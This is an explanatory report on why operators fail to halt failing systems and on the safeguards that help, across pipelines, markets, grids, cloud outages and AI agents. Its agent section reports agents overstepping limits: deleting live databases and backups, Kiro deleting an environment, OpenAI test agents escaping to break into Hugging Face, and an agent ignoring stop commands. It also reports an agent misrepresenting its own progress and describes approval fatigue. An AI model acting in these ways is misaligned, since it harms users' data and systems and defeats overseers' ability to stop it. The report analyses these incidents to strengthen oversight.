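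People may understate such fears in a survey, but the answers suggest that deference and routine matter more than the blame model implies, which is consistent with the NTSB's findings at Enbridge. The blame in the formula can stand for any personal downside of halting, including the awkwardness of going over a colleague's head.

Many oil and construction companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. In a 2011 report by the RAD Group, a consultancy, workers said they stepped in on about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. This is weaker evidence than the hospital trial because it relies on workers' memories and the firm sells training on the subject.

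### When halting does harm

A halt can be more dangerous than the fault. In January 1989 the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 felt heavy vibration and smelled smoke after a fan blade broke in the left engine. They shut down the right engine, which was working. The left engine failed on the approach, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. The crew had the authority and means to stop an engine, but in flight they also needed to know which one was damaged.

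Grid operators face a similar risk, since disconnecting customers may have worsened the 2025 blackout in Spain. The Coast Guard criticised the failure to shut down the Deepwater Horizon's engines, which could ignite gas. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* replied that shutting them down would probably have damaged the connection to the well and stopped the fire pump. In the invented example, if a halt costs $20 million instead of $1 million, the threshold for halting rises from 2 to 40 per cent, and an operator who waits for more evidence is often right.

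Frequent false trips also lead people to disable the protection. Mike Williams, the Deepwater Horizon's chief electronics technician, testified that the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m.

Designers can make operators more willing to halt a system by giving them a more limited way to halt it. The FAA stopped aircraft from taking off and let those in the air land, which reduced the number of flights that depended on the failing network without creating a new danger for those already flying. Enbridge's line was already shut, so its staff only had to delay the restart until someone had inspected the pipe.

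## How AI agents change the time and the understanding available

Enbridge's operators and the FAA's managers had to stop systems with few possible actions. A pump runs or stops, and an aircraft takes off or waits. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out with other software. Companies let agents write and install code, manage databases and buy goods. Agents can therefore fail in more ways than a pump can, and they can do more before anyone checks their work.

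### What an agent does differently

Fixed automation repeats the behaviour that engineers gave it. Nobody at Knight Capital foresaw how its router would fail, but the router could only send orders, so a limit on the firm's positions would have caught the fault. An agent's mistakes vary much more. No single threshold would have stopped both of these mistakes described in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In one, a journalist asked an OpenAI agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In the other, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination.

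Engineers also have less past experience to go on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. An alarm that looks only for known faults will miss new ones.

Running an agent again may not reproduce the fault. NORAD's false missile warnings returned when it repeated the conditions of 3 June 1980, but an agent's model generates each request afresh, so a second run can differ from the first. The agent's own account of what happened is also generated text, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that such accounts can misstate what drove its actions.

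Agents also lengthen the interval between human checks. A chatbot answers and waits for the user to act, while an agent may take hundreds of steps before it reports. Wang and colleagues argue that this interval depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. The same model could be set to ask for approval before every step or to report only at the end.

### What 695 reported incidents contain

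Wang and colleagues studied how failures change as AI agents act more independently. They used two public catalogues of reported AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for agent products, the catalogues' "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original press reports. They excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, caused no actual harm, or caused harm outside its interactions with people.

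They coded the remaining 695 incidents by autonomy. In low-autonomy incidents, a person was involved in each contribution the system made, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In high-autonomy incidents, the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. They also sorted the failures into 12 kinds and assigned each incident every kind its sources supported.

Two of them coded 139 incidents separately to test their agreement. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure. Three of those kinds concern people's opportunity to intervene.

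| Kind of failure | High autonomy (242 incidents) | Low autonomy (453 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 54 (22%) | 6 (1%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 38 (16%) | 114 (25%) |
| People tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and failed | 17 (7%) | 25 (6%) |

An incident can count in more than one row. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the differences in size, so they do not claim that autonomy makes failures faster. The catalogues hold only failures that became public, and a nine-second deletion is more likely to make the news than one that an engineer caught. Most of the high-autonomy incidents also come from the later years of the 2016–2026 corpus, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing newer products with older ones.

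The search also missed some cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 in all, or a quarter of the relevant records.

The rows also mean different things in the two columns. Most of the undetected low-autonomy errors were in finished work that looked correct, such as a A$440,000 report with invented references that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. An undetected high-autonomy error could carry on into later steps. For example, the coding agent from the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw.

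In these counts, all three failures happen at both levels of autonomy. A lack of time is not the only problem with agents, because the coders did not assign it to 188 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents. Some of those may still have been too fast to stop. The catalogues do not record how many actions an agent took after the last human input, or whether it had to ask for approval.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

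PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* relays founder Jeremy Crane's account. He had been using Cursor, a coding tool, with an Anthropic AI model. The agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, and PocketOS's systems were down for more than 30 hours.

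The agent was doing routine work on a test system. According to Wang and colleagues, it used an access token (a digital key) that the company had obtained for managing web addresses. The token could also delete live data, though nothing about it made this obvious. In text it generated afterwards, the agent described the deletion as an attempt to fix a credential mismatch.

Nine seconds is several times longer than the roughly one second people need to react to a simple cue. But to stop the deletion, somebody would have had to read the agent's commands as they appeared, realise that this one was aimed at live data and cancel it. Developers hand over routine tasks so that they do not have to watch them. The deletion also removed the means of recovery, so a quick response afterwards could not undo the harm.

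Crane blames the agent for acting beyond its task. Other developers replied that user error might have contributed. Both could be true, because the agent chose a destructive command and the token allowed it.

### Amazon's Kiro: thirteen hours

In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, stopped working for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both that report and Amazon's response.

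Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The incident affected only one service, a tool that shows customers their costs, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

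Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. That explains why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro chose it. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, gave them the same permissions, and did not require a second person to approve the changes. AWS normally requires that approval, and after the incident it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

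The interruption lasted thirteen hours, but that is not how long people had to prevent it. Public accounts do not include when anyone noticed the deletion. The best chance to prevent the deletion came earlier, when the engineer or a colleague could have reviewed the planned change.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a weekend and a week

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted days, and OpenAI discovered its own role about a week after the attack ended.

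Accounts of the dates differ slightly. OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to OpenAI to examine what the agents had done. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also puts the start on Saturday 11 July, but describes the attack winding down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th.

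| Date (2026) | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to take a compromised internal service offline the same day |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
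| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the link public |

OpenAI therefore identified its agents' role nine days after the intrusion began and seven days after it ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives a slightly longer delay, which fits if it counts to the public statement on 21 July.

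The day Hugging Face detected the attack is less certain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, puts detection "earlier this week", which means Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on the 13th, detection would have been on Saturday the 11th. OpenAI's statement (2026) confirms only that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity when the two security teams connected.

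Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response. The company also reports that AI models helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

OpenAI took about a day after the alert of 19 July to connect its agents to the attack. It had been unaware of the connection for the previous eight days. The main harm was over before the alert arrived, so even an instant response would have come six days too late.

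The earlier alerts are harder to judge. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July and then blocked the security flaw the agents had used. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a different flaw, which nobody knew about. Halting the tests on 27 June would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had kept them off until it understood how the agents were working together. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for responding did not see the significance of this at the time, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

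### Evidence that goes unread

Agents often produce signs of a failure well before the failure itself. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University read the full logs of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent research systems. The median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run.

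In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. The researchers illustrate the problem with an agent from outside the 95 runs that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner in a simulated software company. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

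These figures call for some caution because a language model did the coding, and most of the failures were wrong answers to research questions, with no damage to a live system. The study also covers only failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as many contradictory signs, and if so, a person who stopped an agent at each one would cause many false trips.

The same agent can leave people too little time to intervene or plenty of it. Suppose an agent takes a step every five seconds and reports to its user after 20 minutes, and a fault enters at the median position, about three and a half minutes in. If the faulty step deletes a database, the harm is complete within five seconds. If the fault is a wrong assumption that leads to a deletion at the end, the user has more than 16 minutes to catch it, but will probably not look until the report arrives.

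### Approval requests that become routine

The usual way to close this gap is to make the agent ask before it acts. If the agent waits for approval of every command, a person has time to stop a bad one. Wang and colleagues list several ways this can fail. The agent may skip the request, or the one dangerous operation may not require approval. The agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, which the researchers think happened with Kiro. People may also approve requests without looking at them.

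Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who see repeated requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. It also found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent.

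People can have a high approval rate without being careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests. The important number is the share of harmful requests that people approve, which the 93 per cent figure does not measure.

People have a reason to skim requests when few are harmful. In a made-up example, if a developer receives 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful request arrives about once every five days on average.

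| | Reads each request (30 seconds) | Skims each request (3 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Harmful requests caught | 90% | 20% |
| Harmful requests approved in a year of 250 working days | 5 | 40 |

Skimming requests saves the developer an hour and a half every day, and on average the developer would approve a harmful one less than once a week. Nearly every quick approval turns out well, as pumping past the ten-minute limit usually did at Enbridge.

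Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, think the problem has a more basic cause than inattention. In their account, an agent's user has to pursue a goal, authorise actions, check their accuracy and try to foresee their consequences all at once, while the agent produces plans and messages faster than anyone can review them. Users therefore fall back on shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

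The paper's argument about long-term effects applies Bainbridge's point about lost skill to people who delegate tasks to agents, and adds that newcomers may never acquire the skill to judge an agent's work. If developers train models on users' feedback, careless oversight could also shape later agents. The paper concludes that oversight "degrades the overseer" and calls on companies to design agents around what people need in order to pay attention.

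The operator in Bainbridge's control rooms watched a display on which little happened, while an agent's user may face a steady stream of requests. The result may be the same, because almost nothing either person sees requires intervention.

The paper is a position paper that reviews other people's research and does not test a prediction of its own. Some of that research concerns older automation or tasks such as essay writing, so the paper is stronger evidence that people over-rely on machines than that agents are already causing more disasters. Anthropic's data are also partly evidence against over-reliance. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that some of them had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures do not show whether they stepped in at the right moments.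 Tools for reviewing agents' work are meant to help users do that.

### Which limit was binding

The 2026 inbox case in the table below comes from the Carnegie Mellon study. An agent began deleting the Gmail messages of a Meta employee who works on AI safety. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued and had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

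| Stage, and who could act | More time | Better information | Clearer authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, before the deletion (developer) | No | Probably | No |
| PocketOS, the nine seconds (developer) | Only with many more minutes | No | No |
| Kiro, before the deletion (engineer and colleagues) | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Inbox, after the deletions began (owner) | Only part of the loss | No | No |
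| OpenAI, 27 June–10 July (security staff) | No | Probably | Unlikely |
| OpenAI, 11–13 July (security staff) | No | Probably | No |

At PocketOS, a developer who knew that the token could delete live data would probably have kept it from the agent. Once the command was running, that knowledge would have helped little, and an extra minute would not have helped because nobody was about to intervene.

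The Kiro entries are tentative because the public accounts conflict and leave out what the engineer saw. A plain notice that the tool was about to delete the environment might have been enough to prevent the deletion. A colleague with a recognised right to refuse the change might also have been enough, and AWS added that safeguard afterwards.

OpenAI's staff had enough time to intervene. They had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the attack, and the attack lasted long enough for them to shut down the tests. On 20 July they did so within a day of an alert. More authority would probably not have changed the advice on 27 June, because the on-call staff thought a stop was unnecessary.

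The inbox owner noticed the problem, understood it and had the authority to stop the agent. More time would have saved some of her messages, but she needed a stop command that worked. Laws that require companies to be able to shut down a model address part of this problem, but she was trying to stop one agent on her own computer.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem is not resolved. On 11 July, such an alert could have reached OpenAI's staff before most of the intrusion took place. At PocketOS, an alert that took the full 30 minutes would have arrived nearly 30 minutes after the deletion finished.

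## Safeguards that act without people

When a failure happens too fast for people to intervene, as at PocketOS, a machine has to stop it. People still make the decision, but in advance, by choosing what the machine measures, the threshold at which it acts, what it does then and how the system restarts.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

US share markets have two kinds of automatic halt. The LULD Plan (short for "limit up, limit down"), which regulators approved in 2012, covers one security at a time:

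1. Computers average a share's trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price. They replace the old one only if the new average differs by at least 1 per cent.
2. They set a band around that price, usually 5 per cent each way for large companies and 10 per cent for smaller ones. If the reference price is $25, a large company's shares can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.
3. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, a 15-second clock starts.
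4. If traders execute or cancel all the orders at the limit within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

The band blocks extreme trades immediately, and the 15 seconds allow time for a brief shortage of orders to end. The price jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted lasted less than 1.5 seconds, so they would not have caused a pause if the price then recovered.

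The other kind of halt stops the whole market. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, describes how it works. A program receives the value of the S&P 500 share index every second and compares it with the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent stops it for the rest of the day. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

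### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide halt took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March the index had fallen more than 7 per cent one second after the market opened. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange manually stopped trading in its related futures. Its staff were already on a conference call with the other exchanges when each halt began. They had nothing to diagnose and a rule to follow, but they still took about a minute. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

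The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its members run or trade on these markets, and they could not observe what prices would have done without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which uses a comparison group, found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen furthest.

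On all four days the index fell further after the halt, reaching 12.2 per cent below the previous close on 16 March. The halts were not meant to prevent a fall that reflects bad news. March 2020 is good evidence that the mechanism triggers reliably, but weak evidence that it can stop a malfunction, because no runaway program was driving the market down.

Some critics feared a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. A US advisory committee had cited signs of this in China. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that new market-wide halts there were triggered on their first day. The Working Group found no such effect in the United States. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and then reversed before reaching the trigger.

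### 1,278 pauses in one day

The single-security pauses had a harder test on 24 August 2015, when a sell-off in Asia spread to the United States. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports 1,278 pauses, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products, mostly funds (ETFs) that investors buy and sell like shares. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused, and attributed the price swings to a surge in trading and a shortage of waiting orders, the same combination as in the Flash Crash.

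An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. BlackRock (2015), which sells ETFs, reported that this stopped working for a time because trading in some shares had halted or not yet opened. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two followed the futures price fairly closely. The third paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its average. The pauses may have caused that gap, or the fund may have paused because it was already in the most trouble.

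The market-wide halt arguably should have operated that morning but did not. According to the SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on its own exchange. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies, so the index showed a fall of 5.2 per cent when live prices implied about 8. As with the paper charts in Ohio in 2003, old data made conditions look better than they were.

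The Working Group later considered using the price of a fund or a futures contract instead. It kept the index because a brief shortage of orders in a single product could needlessly halt the whole market.

Exchanges also had different rules for restarting trading after a pause, and ICI, the US fund industry's trade body, thought these differences might have added to the volatility. The SEC approved a modified process in January 2017 (Federal Register, 2017). Some exchanges now extend a pause automatically if the reopening price would be too far from the previous one. After the halts of March 2020, ETFs on exchanges with this feature were less likely to pause again than ETFs without it. Different exchanges list different funds, so the feature may not explain the whole difference.

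### Cutting demand when frequency falls

On a power grid, the quantity to watch is frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe. If generation falls short of demand, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Ignoring the generators' own controls, it falls at a rate of

df/dt = 50 × ΔP / 2H

ΔP is the shortage as a share of generating capacity. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. With H at 5 seconds and a shortage of 10 per cent, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz a second and reaches 49 hertz in two seconds.

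Under-frequency load shedding uses relays in substations, which measure the frequency locally and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls to preset levels. Suppose one group of relays cuts 5 per cent of demand at 49 hertz and a second group cuts another 5 per cent at 48.8. After the first cut the frequency falls half as fast, so it reaches 48.8 hertz 0.8 seconds later, and the second cut stops the fall. The sequence takes about three seconds. The relays need no information about which power station failed.

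On 9 August 2019, a wind farm and a gas-fired power station in Britain stopped generating at almost the same time after a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays automatically disconnected about a million customers. The rest of the country kept its supply, and the network companies reconnected everyone within an hour. Some trains were out of service for much longer, because their own protection had shut them down below 49 hertz and a few could not restart without a technician.

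### Limits on how much and how fast

An exposure limit caps a running total, such as the value of the shares a firm holds. Before each action, a program adds the action's size to the total and blocks the action if the result would exceed the cap. Every action has to pass this check before it leaves the system. Knight's $2 million limit did not stop its orders because nobody had linked the limit to them.

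A rate limit caps speed. In a common design, the token bucket, each action uses up one token. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a minute, so in t minutes the system can take at most B + rt actions. If people need T minutes to notice and stop a fault, and each action does harm c, the worst loss is

c × (B + rT)

An engineer can therefore choose r to suit how quickly people can respond. If a program starts with 20 tokens and gains two each minute, a fault can cause 140 actions in the hour people take to respond. An exposure limit ends the failure by itself, whereas a rate limit only gives people more time, so somebody still has to notice the failure.

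Staged release limits how many servers a software change reaches at first. Engineers install a new version on, say, 1 per cent of their servers, and a program compares the errors there with those on the rest. If the new version does no worse, the program extends it to 10 per cent and then to all. Otherwise, it restores the old version without waiting for a diagnosis.

The early stages of a rollout must last long enough to reveal a fault. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the first servers have to handle about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance that it appears even once. At ten requests a second, that takes 50 minutes.

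A staged release protects only against faults in changes that go through it. Google's faulty policy in June 2025 reached every region within seconds because it was data, which was not released in stages. Automatic rollback helps only if the earlier version is safe, and Knight's old code was the dangerous version.

### Limits outside the model

Companies can apply the same limits to AI agents. The limits have to operate outside the model, because a limit written into an agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. The owner of the inbox repeatedly told her agent to stop, but it kept deleting messages. A gateway, a separate program that every request must pass through, is more dependable. It holds the passwords and tokens, so the agent cannot reach a service any other way.

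The figures in this table are invented.

| Limit | What happens outside the model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | The payment service refuses purchases beyond $50 a day | The agent buys a dozen eggs for $31 |
| Deletion | The database refuses any command that would delete more than 100 records, and keeps deleted records for a week | The agent deletes 100 important records and nobody notices for a week |
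| Requests | The gateway allows 20 requests, then two a minute | One permitted request does serious harm |
| Staged changes | The agent's change runs on a copy, then on 1 per cent of the live data | The fault appears only after the last stage |

A deletion limit has to count records rather than requests, because PocketOS's agent needed only one command to delete the data. Keeping deleted records for a week is more useful than a faster alert, because it extends the time to intervene from nine seconds to seven days. The backups need separate credentials, or the same agent can delete them too.

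A company that limits each agent's spending also needs a cap on the total, because a fault shared by 1,000 agents with $50 daily limits can cost $50,000 a day.

### When the automation is the fault

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how, in October 2025, the company's automation removed the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers find DynamoDB through a DNS record, which lists its numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans for the record, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them.

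1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up of old plans. It deleted the plan that had just come into use, and with it every address for DynamoDB in northern Virginia.

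The deletion, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the record. Engineers identified the record as the source of the failure at 12:38 a.m. and had restored it by 2:25.

The deletion that caused the outage happened too quickly for anyone to stop it by hand. Diagnosis took 50 of the outage's 157 minutes. A program that refused to publish an empty record would probably have prevented the outage. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

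Automatic protection then prolonged the disruption. AWS's load balancers distribute requests among servers, and a health-check system removes equipment that seems to have failed. That morning AWS was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks on healthy equipment alternated between failing and passing. The extra work slowed the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of use.

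AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers turned off the failover, which ended the connection errors. They had the authority to do this, so their understanding of the problem was probably the limit for most of those 164 minutes, although AWS does not say when they realised the checks were wrong.

### Why most trips are false

Suppose a system has one real fault every 10,000 hours, and its protection catches every fault but also trips falsely once every 1,000 hours. In 10,000 hours the protection trips eleven times, and ten of those trips are false.

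The protection may still be worth having, because about 9 per cent of its trips are responses to real faults. That is well above the 2 per cent at which halting became worthwhile in the pipeline-style example, where a halt costs $1 million and the loss is $50 million. But an operator who works 1,800 hours a year sees about two trips a year and a real fault only about once in five and a half years. The chance that her first five trips are all false is 62 per cent.

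People learn from false trips. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms proved true. If only one alarm in eleven were true, they would ignore most of the real ones. With an automatic trip, the equivalent of ignoring an alarm is to reset the device without looking for a cause, or to switch it off, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew did with the automatic sounding of their general alarm.

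Regulators can react in much the same way. The market-wide trading halt first took effect on 27 October 1997, after a fall of 4.5 per cent, and the exchanges closed for the day after a fall of about 7 per cent. The SEC's staff noted that shares had already fallen by 4.5 per cent on 11 days since 1945. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 10 per cent and allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. On 6 May 2010 the market fell about 9 per cent shortly after 2:30 p.m., and share trading continued. The exchanges then lowered the first trigger to 7 per cent.

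Designers can often reduce false trips without missing more faults. One method is to install three sensors and trip only when at least two signal a fault. If each sensor gives a false signal once every 1,000 hours, and the signal lasts an hour, two false signals will overlap about once in 167,000 hours (3 × 2 × (1/1,000)² times an hour).

| False trips | Real trips in 10,000 hours | False trips in 10,000 hours | Share that are false |
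|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| One per 10,000 hours | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One per 167,000 hours | 1 | 0.06 | 6% |

The last row assumes that the sensors fail independently. Voting would not have helped AWS if every check had tested servers missing the same settings.

### Failures nobody foresaw

A preset rule can cover failures that nobody foresaw if it responds to an effect rather than a particular cause. A position limit would have stopped Knight's router whatever had gone wrong inside it, and a frequency relay works the same way whether lightning or a software fault took the power station offline. The main objection to automatic protection, that preset rules cover only the failures someone foresaw, applies to rules that look for a particular cause.

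Someone still has to choose the right effect to measure. A five-second pause in one futures contract interrupted the Flash Crash, but the crash continued in shares that had no such pause. Many harmful actions, such as the invented references in Deloitte's report, also cross no threshold because each looks like ordinary work.

Protective devices can also spread a disturbance when many of them trip together. In Britain in 2019, protection on many small generators disconnected them, which deepened the power shortage, and early disconnections helped to bring down the Iberian grid in 2025. Investors' automatic orders can have the same effect. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, told InvestmentNews that on 24 August 2015 his clients' stop-loss orders, meant to sell after a fall of 15 per cent, sold after a fall of 30 per cent. When many such orders sell at once into a market with few buyers,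 they push the price down far enough to trigger more orders.

Designers can reduce this risk by setting thresholds at different levels, as in load shedding, and by limiting how much the protection can do. AWS is adding a "velocity control" that caps the capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. But when the equipment really is broken, the cap will make the load balancer keep sending customers to some of it.

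## Safeguards that help people understand and act

A cap or a rate limit gives people time, but they may use it to investigate the wrong cause, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they suspected an attack. When understanding rather than speed limits intervention, an organisation can reduce what people have to know before they can stop the harm. It can also protect the displays, logs and connections they need to find out the rest.

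### Stopping the harm before finding the cause

Site reliability engineers keep large online services running, and many of them mitigate a failure before diagnosing it. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), written while Mace was a site reliability engineer at Google, describes several common generic mitigations.

| Mitigation | What engineers do | What they still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Restore an earlier version of a program or its data | That the earlier version is safe |
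| Drain | Send traffic to another site | That the other site does not share the fault |
| Quarantine | Isolate one server, user or stream of requests | Which one is affected |
| Degrade | Do less work for each request | That the service is overloaded |
| Add capacity | Bring in more servers | That more servers would relieve the fault |

Engineers who mitigate a failure before investigating it can stop the harm to users without waiting to find the cause, design a repair and install it. Mace argues that teams should judge themselves by the time they take to mitigate, because building broad mitigations is far easier than speeding up diagnosis.

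Suppose harm lasts T minutes if engineers diagnose first, a mitigation takes m minutes, and it works with probability s. If they cannot investigate at the same time, trying the mitigation first costs m + (1 − s)T minutes on average, which is less than T when

s > m/T

If a rollback takes ten minutes and diagnosis and repair take two hours, the rollback is worth trying first when it has more than an 8 per cent chance of working.

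This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. If the rollback also has a 5 per cent chance of doing as much harm as another 1,000 minutes of outage, that risk adds the equivalent of 50 minutes of outage on average, and the rollback needs a 50 per cent chance of working to be worth trying. Knight Capital's rollback carried such a risk, and nobody there had assessed it. Mace warns that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback until an outage proves otherwise.

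Her method still requires a rough diagnosis. If a new release is causing errors at one site, draining that site helps only until the next site installs the same release, perhaps half an hour later. Engineers who work across many systems may be better at this kind of diagnosis. In a study of its own incident responders, Google found that reliability engineers debug in a more generic way, while software engineers on product teams tend to check the logs earlier.

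### A way in that survives the failure

Out-of-band access helps only if it keeps working during the failure. Rogers had none in its 2022 outage, and Facebook's went down along with its main network in 2021.

Besides a separate network connection, people need separate power, phones that still work and a separate way to log in. The login is easy to overlook. In February 2017, missing login tokens signed millions of people out of Google devices and services. Any emergency route that relied on the same tokens would have been useless. Engineers can look for such dependencies by cutting off the main system during a quiet hour, then trying to read its state and stop something through the emergency route.

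Most evidence for out-of-band access comes from organisations that lacked it, because companies whose second route worked have shorter outages and less to report. A second route also gives attackers another way in, so it needs its own security.

For an AI agent, the equivalent is a log that the agent cannot alter and a stop control that ends its process from outside. The owner of the inbox had such a control only at her computer.

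### Displays of what is actually happening

The best evidence for better displays is the relief-valve experiment at Halden. All seven failures were among the seven crews with the misleading display. If the display had made no difference, the chance of this would have been 1 in 3,432.

A display should show a valve's measured position, not the last command sent to it. It should also show when a reading is old or missing, which Ohio's paper charts and Citigroup's trading screen did not. Where a system has a reserve that can run out, as the Iberian grid did, operators need to see how much is left.

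An alarm system needs a regular test signal, or heartbeat, so that people can tell when it has stopped working. If FirstEnergy's software had sent a test event every minute, and a separate device had warned the operators when two in a row failed to arrive, the operators would have known by about 14:17 that they had no alarms. That was 48 minutes before the second major line failed and more than an hour and a half before the cascade.

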